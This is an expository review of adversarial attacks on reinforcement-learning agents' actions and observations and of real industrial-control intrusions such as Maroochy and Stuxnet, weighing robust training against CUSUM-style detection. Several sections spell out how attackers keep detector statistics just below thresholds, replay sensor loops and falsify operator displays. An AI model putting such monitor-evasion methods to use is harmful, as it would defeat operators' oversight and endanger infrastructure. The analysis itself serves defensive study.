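Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, describe two ways in which an attacker can interfere. In the first, the attacker's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the second, the system executes a mixture,

(1 − α) × agent's action + α × attacker's action.

Suppose α is 0.1, the agent sends a motor the command +1, and the attacker wants −1. Under replacement, the motor receives +1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. Under mixing, it receives 0.8 every time. Tessler and colleagues liken replacement to a sudden push and mixing to a constant force such as extra weight.

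Both versions are games in which the agent maximises the return and the attacker minimises it. Under replacement, the agent has a best policy that never randomises, because only one side's action takes effect at each step, so neither side has to guess what the other will do. Under mixing, the two actions combine, so being predictable can hurt the agent. For example, suppose the reward is the absolute value of the executed command. An agent that always sends +1 earns 0.8, because the attacker answers with −1, while an agent that chooses +1 or −1 by coin toss earns 0.9 on average, whatever the attacker does.

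The coin flip helps only because the attacker in this model doesn't see the result. Russo and Proutiere's attacker reads each command before altering it, so it could always choose the opposite and limit the reward to 0.8.

Tessler and colleagues trained one network to control the robot and another to disturb it. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 on Hopper, with five training runs per setting, and chose 0.1. They kept the same settings for other MuJoCo tasks. On most of them, both versions did better than the ordinary learning algorithm, DDPG, when random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own, when the robot's mass changed, and when nothing disturbed the robot. But on InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, training with replacement did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the attacker was too strong for the agent to learn the task at all.

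Random actions and changed masses test an agent less severely than an attacker who has learned to do harm. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used the replacement version as a comparison method and found it "lacking in robustness".

### Spending a limited budget

In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) looked for the most harmful way to alter a trained agent's actions. Their attacker can change every action, knows the agent's network and has a copy of its simulator. The agent has no active defence.

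The simpler attack treats each step separately. The attacker uses the agent's own network to estimate how good each command is, shifts the command in the direction that lowers this estimate fastest, and shrinks the shift to fit a size limit. The limit applies to all the motors together, so the attacker can concentrate the shift on the joints that matter most.

The look-ahead attack has a single budget for a whole window of steps:

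1. The attacker simulates the agent's next steps and computes a harmful change for each one.
2. It divides the budget among the steps according to the sizes of these changes.
3. It makes only the first change, subtracts its size from the budget, and plans again with a window one step shorter.

In the published algorithm, the simulated agent follows the path it would take without further changes, so each plan is slightly wrong. Replanning at every step limits the error. Lee and colleagues found that the look-ahead attack reduced performance significantly more than the step-by-step attack when both had the same total budget.

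An invented example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a robot is about to land from a jump. A unit change causes a loss of 1 on each of the next four steps and 5 on the fifth, when the robot lands. An attacker who makes a unit change on every step causes a total loss of 9, while one who applies all five units at the landing causes a loss of 25.

The second attack is also much easier to detect. If every step has equal Gaussian noise, the evidence grows with the square of the change, so one change of five units gives five times as much evidence as five changes of one unit. If the attacker can give away only as much evidence as the five one-unit changes do, it does best by making the change at each step proportional to the harm per unit at that step, which raises the loss from 9 to only 12. Lee and colleagues' formulation also allows a budget on the sum of squares, which would match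 the evidence in this example. They say a budget can represent how noticeable an attack is, or a physical limit such as energy.

### Changing actions while the agent learns

An attacker who is present during training can teach the agent a bad policy and then stop interfering. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who wants the agent to learn a target policy. If the agent's action matches the target policy, the attacker leaves it alone. Otherwise the attacker replaces it with the action that leads to the least total reward if the agent follows the target policy afterwards. The agent gets poor results from everything except the target policy, so it learns to follow that policy. The target can be a bad policy, as long as it doesn't prescribe the worst action in any state.

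The expected number of actions the attacker changes is at most the bound on the agent's regret (the reward it loses while learning) divided by the smallest gap in value between a target action and the worst action. If the regret over a million steps is at most 10,000 and the gap is 0.5, the attacker changes at most 20,000 actions on average, or 2%. Liu and Lai also prove that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the system or the learning algorithm can do nearly as well by estimating values from observations. Their proofs cover finite sets of states and actions, not neural networks.

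This attack would be hard to detect after training. Once the agent follows the target policy, the system executes its commands unchanged, so a test that compares commands with responses would find almost no discrepancy.

### Training against the best attack

An agent normally estimates the value of an action by assuming that the system will execute its later actions as sent. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, add a second estimate, which assumes that an attacker will change every later action in the most harmful way that a size limit allows:

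Q_adv(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of [min over δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)].

Here a′ is the agent's next action and δ is the attacker's change to it. If the policy chooses a′ at random, the formula also averages over a′ before taking the minimum. Nie and colleagues prove that repeated use of this formula converges to the value under the best attack, so they don't need to train a separate attacker. They then train the policy to maximise a weighted combination of the ordinary value and the value under attack. When improving these two values would change the policy in conflicting directions, one version of the method removes the conflicting part of each change before updating the policy.

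They combined the method with TD3, a successor to DDPG, and compared it with three alternatives. One was ordinary TD3, another was TD3 trained with random noise on its actions, and the third was the approach of Tessler and colleagues. For that approach, they report the better result of the replacement and mixing versions. The size limit was between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the task, while commands in these tasks range from −1 to 1. Each cell gives the average return without an attack, followed by the return under the strongest attack tested:

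| Task | Ordinary | Random noise | Tessler and colleagues | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

A policy that withstands random changes may still be very vulnerable to small changes chosen by an attacker. On Ant, random changes within the size limit reduced the ordinary agent's return by 2%, while the strongest attack reduced it by 87%.

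The new method had the highest return in every column of Nie and colleagues' comparison, but it did not prevent most of the damage. Under the strongest attack, its agents lost between 54% and 75% of their normal return. On HalfCheetah they lost 73%, slightly more than the ordinary agent's 70%, and finished with a higher return only because they started with one. Their lead over agents trained with random noise was never much more than one standard error. The advantage was clearer against a weaker attack that minimises the ordinary value estimate, and also when Nie and colleagues combined the method with another learning algorithm, PPO. On Hopper, the combined method's return under the strongest attack was 2,575, compared with 1,473 for ordinary PPO.

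Normal performance did not drop in these experiments. However, Nie and colleagues tuned the size limit and the weighting for each task, which may account for part of the gain. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's strength has to guess at these settings. In their tests, putting more weight on the ordinary value helped against weak attacks, and putting less on it helped against strong ones.

Here, the approach of Tessler and colleagues reduced the normal return by 87% on Ant and 85% on HalfCheetah, although they had found that such training improves normal performance. One reason may be that they compared it with DDPG, while Nie and colleagues compared it with TD3. Tuning may also have mattered, since Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper, where the normal return fell by only 9%.

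The strongest attack in these tests may not be the worst possible, because it relies on a learned value estimate and an approximate search for the minimum. PPO policies choose actions at random, so an attacker who read each command before changing it could also do more harm than one who had to choose the change first.

### Removing actions instead of replacing them

A fault, a withdrawn permission or an intruder can also remove one of an agent's actions entirely. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) compares removing actions with replacing them in Kuhn poker, where two players each hold one of three cards and can only bet or pass. A player facing a bet calls by betting and folds by passing. The attacker targets one player, who has six possible decision points, and both players keep learning during the attack.

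Over ten training runs, the targeted player's average reward per hand was −0.02 without an attack. It was −0.24 when a learned attacker replaced the player's actions and −1.01 when a learned attacker removed them. A player can lose at most 2 per hand.

Kujur concludes that removing actions does about four times as much damage as replacing them, because only replacement leaves the agent able to choose. Kuhn poker is a poor test of this claim because players have only two actions, so removing one forces the other. When the learned attacker could act at all six decision points, it made the player open with a bet only on the middle card, call with the worst card and fold the best. An opponent who fully exploits this play wins 1.17 per hand, which is close to the measured loss.

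An attacker who can replace either action with the other could force the same play as one who removes an action, so replacement can do at least as much harm as removal. The gap must therefore come from how the experiment trained or restricted the replacing attacker. This attacker may have learned to swap the two actions at certain decision points, which a player who keeps learning could undo by choosing the opposite action there.

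Learned removal did only slightly more harm than random removal in this game. Random removal at all six decision points led to an average reward of −0.92, compared with −0.98 for learned removal. The difference was larger in versions of Leduc poker, which has three actions. In the largest version, with 5,531 decision points, random removal lowered the reward per hand from −0.09 to −0.63, and learned removal lowered it to −3.00. Kujur also tested a game in which a runner on a grid has to reach a goal without being caught. Always removing the move "up" did no harm, because the runner found another route, but learned removal lowered its reward from 0.70 to −0.58. These larger tests compare learned removal with random removal, not with replacement.

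In Leduc poker, much of the damage came from further learning. When actions were first removed from a normally trained player during testing, its reward fell from 0.05 to −0.58. When training continued under the attack, the reward fell to −2.65, probably because the opponent learned to exploit the missing actions.

Kujur doesn't test detection, but removing actions this way should be easy to notice. The agent receives a shortened list of legal actions before it chooses, so a program that knows the rules could compare that list with the full set.

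### How visible would these attacks be?

The robot studies limit how far an attacker can move each command, but a small change is not necessarily hard to detect. Their simulators also have very little randomness that could hide a change. Lee and colleagues model the next state as a fixed function of the current state and the executed action, and the standard MuJoCo tasks work the same way, with randomness only in the starting position. After one step, an agent with an exact copy of the simulator could therefore detect any change that affected the next state.

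A real agent's model would be imperfect. Suppose Ant's model is so poor that its errors are equivalent to Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, half the commands' full range, on each of the eight motor commands. An attacker who shifts every command by 0.2 then gives the detector 0.16 nats of evidence per step. If false alarms are 10,000 steps apart on average, a detector that knows the attack needs about 58 steps to detect it. An episode normally lasts up to 1,000 steps. This calculation treats the model's errors as independent from step to step. Real errors tend to persist, and a real detector wouldn't know the attack, so detection would take longer.

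### Illusory attacks and a detector that misses them

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, ran a detector on attacked neural-network agents, but their attacker falsifies the agent's observations, not its actions. They limit D(normal ‖ attack) over the agent's whole record of observations and actions, and train the attacker with reinforcement learning to minimise the agent's reward within this limit.

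They also built a perfectly undetectable version of the attack. The attacker first reports a mirror image of the true starting state, which is equally probable in these tasks. It then applies the agent's actions to a simulator and reports the simulated observations from then on. The agent controls a simulated system that behaves normally, while the real system receives actions meant for a different state.

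The detector is a learned model of the dynamics that gives each step an anomaly score. Franzmeyer and colleagues fed the scores to a CUSUM rule, which they set to give a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. The table gives the average return, with the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm in brackets. The first two attacks had the larger of the two size limits that they tried:

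| Task | No attack | Attack with no limit on KL divergence | Attack with a limit on KL divergence | Perfectly undetectable attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |

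The detector caught nearly every attack that ignored stealth but almost none of those with limited KL divergence, which still did great harm in most cases. However, Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned that limit to the sensitivity of this detector, so another detector might do better. On HalfCheetah, the limited attack raised no alarms in 1,000 episodes, although normal operation would have raised about 30. The attacked episodes therefore looked more regular than normal ones, and a detector that also reacts to unusually low scores might have caught them.

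Ten university students also watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked as different 34% of the normal clips, 32% of the clips with a limited attack, and more than 80% of those with cruder attacks. The study collected about 120 judgements of normal clips and about 120 of clips with a limited attack, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between them. The students had never studied these systems and were not trained operators.

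Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, say that illusory attacks don't scale to agents that see images. They use an image-generating model to produce realistic false views, such as a street with the pedestrian on the crossing removed. They report that this reduced rewards by more than half and broke every known defence. They argue that earlier defences looked strong because size-limited attacks could barely change what an image shows. An anomaly detector also rated their attack as more normal, but they had used that kind of detector to guide the attack, so this isn't an independent test of stealth.

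The low detection rates for illusory attacks don't apply to attacks on actions, because an attacker who can alter only actions can't falsify the system's response. The high detection rates for cruder attacks may not apply either, because they were measured on false observations. Russo and Proutiere tested detectors on altered actions, but in a small inventory model with known probabilities, while Franzmeyer and colleagues tested one on neural-network agents with altered observations. A direct test would train an attacker to avoid a learned detector while altering a neural-network agent's actions, then measure the return lost before the detector raises an alarm.

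### Robust training or detection?

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried robust training and related methods against false observations. They measured harm on a scale where 100 is the worst any attack achieved. Against their strongest conventional attack, adding random noise to the agent's inputs reduced the harm from 85 to 50 for small changes, but only from 87 to 72 for larger ones. Training alongside an attacker reduced it by 10 points for small changes and 8 for larger ones. Against a weaker attack with small changes, the noise apparently raised the harm from 3 to 64, although the paper's text reports an average improvement of 61% for small changes.

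In the same experiments, the detector caught nearly all the large conventional attacks. Detection therefore looks better suited to large changes, and robust training to changes that are too small or too brief to detect in time. But detecting an attack doesn't necessarily prevent its harm, although Franzmeyer and colleagues count the harm as zero in every episode with an alarm. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, so the attacked episodes lasted only about nine steps. Even an immediate alarm would have left the operator almost no time to act.

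The two defences also reduce return by different amounts when there is no attack. A 3% false-alarm rate would reduce the normal return by about 3% if every false alarm eliminated an episode's reward. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, the older action-robust training reduced return by between 9% and 87%, while their own method caused no measurable reduction.

Their figures for Ant give a rough idea of how much reward each defence could save, assuming that episodes last 1,000 steps, that the harm builds up evenly, and that the agent can return to normal performance after an alarm. Over a full episode, the strongest attack then reduces the ordinary agent's reward by about 4,800 and the robustly trained agent's by about 3,400. An alarm after 100 steps would limit these losses to about 480 and 340. Under these assumptions, detection saves far more than robust training, and combining them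 saves the most. The assumptions are much less plausible for Hopper, because a fall ends the episode and an alarm cannot undo it.

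## Physical test systems and real incidents

In the simulations, a detector compared every step with a model of the system, but real control rooms may not have such a detector. When a former contractor began interfering with the sewage pumps of Maroochy Shire, Australia, in early 2000, the operators didn't even have a log of the messages on their radio network.

### Maroochy: an attack that looked like a faulty installation

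*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) reconstructs the attack from court documents and other public records. The sewage system had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that started and stopped the pumps on instructions from a control centre and sent back alarms. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. After the council refused him a job, he drove around the area with stolen equipment, sending false commands by radio and altering the stations' settings.

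Pumps didn't run when they should have, alarms never reached the central computer, and stations lost contact. The operators first blamed installation errors because the system was new. The contractor reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the settings kept changing.

The contractor then started recording all the radio traffic. One of its employees traced false messages to a device using station 14's number, although the real station 14 was working properly. He gave the real station a new number, so any further message from "14" had to be false. Like the secret random signals described earlier, this worked because the attacker didn't know about the change. It stopped working when the attacker switched to another number. On 16 March, the engineers confirmed that a person was causing the faults. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the faults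 had gone unexplained for nearly two months by then.

The attack went on after the engineers had recognised it. Idaho National Laboratory dates the main spill, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage, to 26 March, ten days after the engineers confirmed the cause. The interference continued until police arrested Boden on 23 April, and the number of faults didn't return to normal until October.

The sources disagree on some points. Idaho National Laboratory says the attack began in late January, while Abrams and Weiss give 9 February for the first offences and about 28 February for the acts behind the convictions. Their overview describes the arrest as a lucky traffic stop, but their detailed account says Boden was already under surveillance. According to Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, private investigators hired by the water utility told police where he was. Abrams and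 Weiss report that his appeal failed, but according to Queensland Judgments, a database of court decisions, the appeal court set aside six of the 30 convictions and left his two-year sentence in place.

Before the attack, the system never had more than three or four faults a day. If the daily number followed a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the attack raised the mean to 3, a CUSUM test on the daily count, with false alarms about 1,000 days apart, would have raised the alarm after about five days. But the operators already knew that they had too many faults. They needed evidence of the cause, and a count of faults can't distinguish an attacker from a bad installation.

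### Stuxnet: normal readings from a damaged plant

The Stuxnet malware sabotaged centrifuges at the uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran, by changing how fast they spun, as Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) note in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. In one of its attacks, the malware hid its activity by recording 21 seconds of sensor readings and replaying them in a loop. The control-room screens and any alarm software then received normal values, while the plant's legitimate control program kept running on false inputs.

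It is uncertain how long the sabotage lasted, but the damage suggests roughly when it happened. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* describes a major problem, with Stuxnet as the suspected cause, that directly affected at least 11 cascades in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. The report also cites officials who said that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a year anyway, so broken machines alone were not a sign of sabotage.

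Zetter (2011) traces the discovery of Stuxnet to 17 June 2010, when a computer security specialist in Belarus read a report about a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. The discovery was unrelated to the centrifuges, and the period in which the cascades failed had ended nearly five months earlier.

A loop this short is much easier to detect than the replays assumed in the theory, which use a recording long enough to cover the whole attack. Sensor noise almost never repeats exactly, so a program that compared each reading with the one 21 seconds earlier could have exposed the loop within a minute, provided the sensors recorded enough digits for the noise to show. The attack was therefore statistically detectable, but it only had to deceive people and alarm routines that checked whether the values looked normal.

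### Confirmed changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent government warnings describe simpler attacks on equipment that its owners had connected to the internet. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* reported that intruders had tampered with water pressure values at a water facility, which degraded service to the community. Intruders also changed the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo on a farm, which could have become dangerous if nobody had noticed in time. The Watch, which dates the alert to 29 October, writes that the intruders tampered with pressure "valves", but the word in the alert is "values". That wording leaves open which setting they changed, though the degraded service confirms a physical effect.

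The FBI and six other agencies published the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* in April 2026 and updated it in July. According to the summary in Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), attackers changed or deleted the programs in industrial controllers, falsified the data on operators' screens, and disabled shutdown and alarm functions.

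When an attacker rewrites the controller's program instead of altering its commands on the way to the actuator, commands and responses still match, as they do when an agent has learned a bad policy. To notice the change, an operator would have to compare the commands with those the approved program would have sent, or check the program itself.

In late July 2026, intruders attacked more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and others in several states. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* describes how they locked operators out by changing passwords and network addresses. Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, reports pressure loss and flooding. These are the best-known attacks of 2026, and attacks of this kind are easy to notice. They are not clear examples of altered commands, however,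 because a plant can suffer both pressure loss and flooding when its operators lose control, even without a false command.

All these incidents affected conventional controllers, which follow rules that engineers wrote. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026) compares the controllers in the July attacks to a household thermostat. The likelihood-ratio test would still work with a learned controller, but these incidents can't show how a learned policy would react to altered actions or how soon its operators would notice.

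### Attacks on a real water-treatment plant

In a physical experiment, the researchers know when each attack began and can measure what it did. Urbina and colleagues used a room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages. Their detectors predict the next sensor reading from a model and examine the error. The simpler test raises an alarm when a single error exceeds a threshold. The other is a form of CUSUM that needs no knowledge of the attack:

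S₀ = 0, and Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ),

where r is the prediction error and δ is an allowance that keeps S close to zero in normal operation.

| Attack | Detector | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False high pH readings | Linear model, both tests | Probability 0.01 | Both tests raised an alarm |
| Acid pump ignores "off" commands | Linear model, both tests | Probability 0.01 | Only CUSUM raised an alarm |
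| Hidden attack on pH, about 4 minutes | Linear model, CUSUM | 0.5 to 2 minutes apart | pH could fall below 5 in under 3 minutes |
| Hidden attack on pH, about 4 minutes | Best nonlinear model, CUSUM | 0.5 to 2 minutes apart | pH needed over 5 minutes to fall below 5 |
| Hidden false water levels, about 40 minutes | Single-error test | Up to about 150 minutes apart | Tank could overflow unless false alarms were very frequent |
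| Hidden false water levels, about 40 minutes | CUSUM | 170 minutes apart | Error stayed below 0.3 m, so no spill |

The attack on the acid pump matches the theory most closely because the executed action differed from the intended one. The pump kept running after the controller had switched it off, while false status messages indicated that it had stopped. No single prediction error was large enough to raise an alarm, but CUSUM added up the small ones. Urbina and colleagues plot the pH during both crude attacks but do not state how far it had moved by the time of the alarm. They also warn that a false-alarm probability means little without knowing how often the detector makes a decision. With one decision per second, a probability of 0.01 would mean a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

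For the hidden attacks, the paper assumes that the attacker knows the model, the test and its threshold, and always keeps the test statistic just below the threshold. The attacker's target in the pH experiment was a pH of 5, because more acidic water damages the plant's filter membranes. The best nonlinear model slowed the attacker but couldn't stop it indefinitely. The results for a smaller nonlinear model are inconsistent. In one part of the paper, it keeps the pH above 5 for four minutes, but in another, the attacker gets the pH below 5 in less than three.

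The false-alarm setting in the pH experiment is far from practical. If false alarms occur at random and are at most two minutes apart on average, four minutes of normal operation pass without an alarm no more than about 14% of the time, so an attack that never raises an alarm would look suspicious. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) makes this point about "zero-alarm" attacks in general and contrasts them with "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms at the detector's usual false-alarm rate. An operator who only counts alarms would see no difference during a hidden attack.

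The water-level result is more useful. The attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one, so the controller, which stops filling at 0.8 m, closed the inlet too late. The tank overflows at 1.1 m. With CUSUM set to give one false alarm every 170 minutes, no undetected attack made the tank overflow. At one reading per second, that is about one false alarm per 10,000 readings, the same rate as in the earlier examples of detection delay.

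Urbina and colleagues call this rate tolerable, although it would mean eight or nine false alarms a day from a single tank. The estimate also comes from only eight hours of normal operation, in which a detector with this setting gives about three false alarms. With so few alarms, the true average time between them could plausibly be anything from one hour to thirteen.

### Hidden from which test?

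CUSUM limits the damage because it adds up errors across steps. The single-error test lets an attacker falsify every reading by the full threshold, so the deviation grows by that amount at each step. With CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold only once, and after that each error has to stay at or below the allowance δ.

The allowance δ has to be larger than the average size of the normal errors, which is 0.8 standard deviations if they are Gaussian. An attacker could add a constant shift of 0.8 standard deviations and remove the normal noise, and this CUSUM would never raise an alarm. If the attacker kept the noise, the same shift would provide 0.32 nats of evidence per step to a likelihood-ratio test, enough to detect the attack in about 30 steps with false alarms 10,000 steps apart. Removing the noise makes the attack even easier to detect with any test that checks for missing noise.

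An experiment on the same plant and on a water-distribution testbed supports this. According to an abstract in the archive of CPS-VO, a network for research on cyber-physical systems, the experimenters trained a program to recognise sensors and processes by the pattern of their noise. It identified many of the sensors with more than 90% accuracy and detected zero-alarm attacks that had escaped the statistical detectors they were designed to evade. These experiments measure how well an attacker can avoid a particular test, while the theorems of Bai and colleagues and of Russo and Proutiere limit what an attacker can hide from the best test.

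Urbina and colleagues also recorded network traffic at a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers. They couldn't attack the facility, so they calculated how far an attacker could have falsified the recorded signals without being detected. This limit was smaller when a model predicted a signal with the help of a closely related one, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

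The researchers didn't test hidden actuator attacks on real equipment because keeping the prediction errors small would have meant switching the pumps on and off so rapidly that they broke. The physical evidence on hidden attacks therefore comes mainly from falsified measurements, and hidden actuator attacks have been tested only in a simulated power grid.

In that simulation, the attacker could hold the grid's frequency away from its 60 Hz target without an alarm if the controller responded only to the current error. If the controller also added up past errors, it kept correcting until the frequency returned to 60 Hz. The detector predicted how the frequency should respond to these corrections, so the attacker had to reduce its interference to zero to stay hidden. The frequency could still deviate widely for a short time, and Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden change of more than 0.5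 Hz can permanently damage equipment. They assumed the attacker knew future electricity demand perfectly. A real attacker would have to guess, and a wrong guess could trigger an alarm, which makes actuator attacks harder to hide than sensor attacks.

### Why the real attacks went unnoticed

None of the incidents clearly involved an attacker hiding in the way the theory describes, by leaving too little evidence for any test. At Maroochy, there was plenty of evidence, but nobody recorded it at first, and the operators attributed the faults to the installation. At Natanz, false readings concealed the state of the machines. In the US cases of 2026, attackers falsified displays and switched off alarms.

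Natanz comes closest to the theory in one respect, because frequent ordinary breakages can hide additional ones. If 10% of 1,000 centrifuges fail each year, about two break each week. If an attack broke one more each week, a CUSUM test designed for both rates and set to give one false alarm every ten years would take about four months to detect it. But the operators can hardly have missed a problem that affected 11 cascades in three months. As at Maroochy, they could see the damage but did not know its cause.

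This is a limit of the tests as well as of the people who run them. A test that compares normal operation with attack allows for only those two possibilities, but a plant can also have leaks, worn parts or badly installed software. If 99 out of 100 real changes in a plant's behaviour come from such faults, an operator whose alarm correctly signals a change should still expect a fault. The theory's detection delay also excludes the time needed to find the cause after the alarm.

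Repairs can make an investigation harder because they add messages to the record that engineers need to interpret. At his trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or staff errors could have caused some of the messages in evidence, and pointed to identical messages sent from other addresses on the same day. Expert witnesses replied that maintenance staff had sent those while trying to undo the damage.

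### The attacks that nobody reports

The known incidents are a biased sample, because they include only attacks that someone recognised and made public. Suppose 100 attacks are crude and 100 are well hidden, and operators recognise 80 of the crude ones and two of the hidden ones. Crude attacks then make up 98% of the known cases, although they are half of the total. The absence of statistically hidden attacks from the record is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

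The sample is also limited to incidents that have been disclosed. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) covers only disclosed and documented malicious incidents, and notes that no comprehensive public compilation existed. An opinion article in the trade magazine Control complains that discussions of industrial security leave out even publicly documented attacks that caused physical damage. Its author suspects that this is because network monitoring didn't find them. Attackers' motives also affect which incidents become known. The hacktivists in the Canadian alert wanted media attention, so they had little reason to hide.

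Stuxnet suggests that the record of real incidents may be missing stealthy attacks. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) distinguishes the well-known attack from a stealthier one on the system that protected the cascades. It concludes that nobody would have discovered the stealthier attack without the later, less sophisticated version. Nobody can test that claim, but if it is right, the stealthier attack is on record only because the attackers later became careless.

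Test systems don't have this problem, since the experimenters know about every attack, including those that no detector finds. But test systems can't show how often real attackers go undetected. A utility could learn something about its own chances of noticing an attack by making harmless changes to its commands without warning the operators, then counting how many changes they report and how many they attribute to faults.
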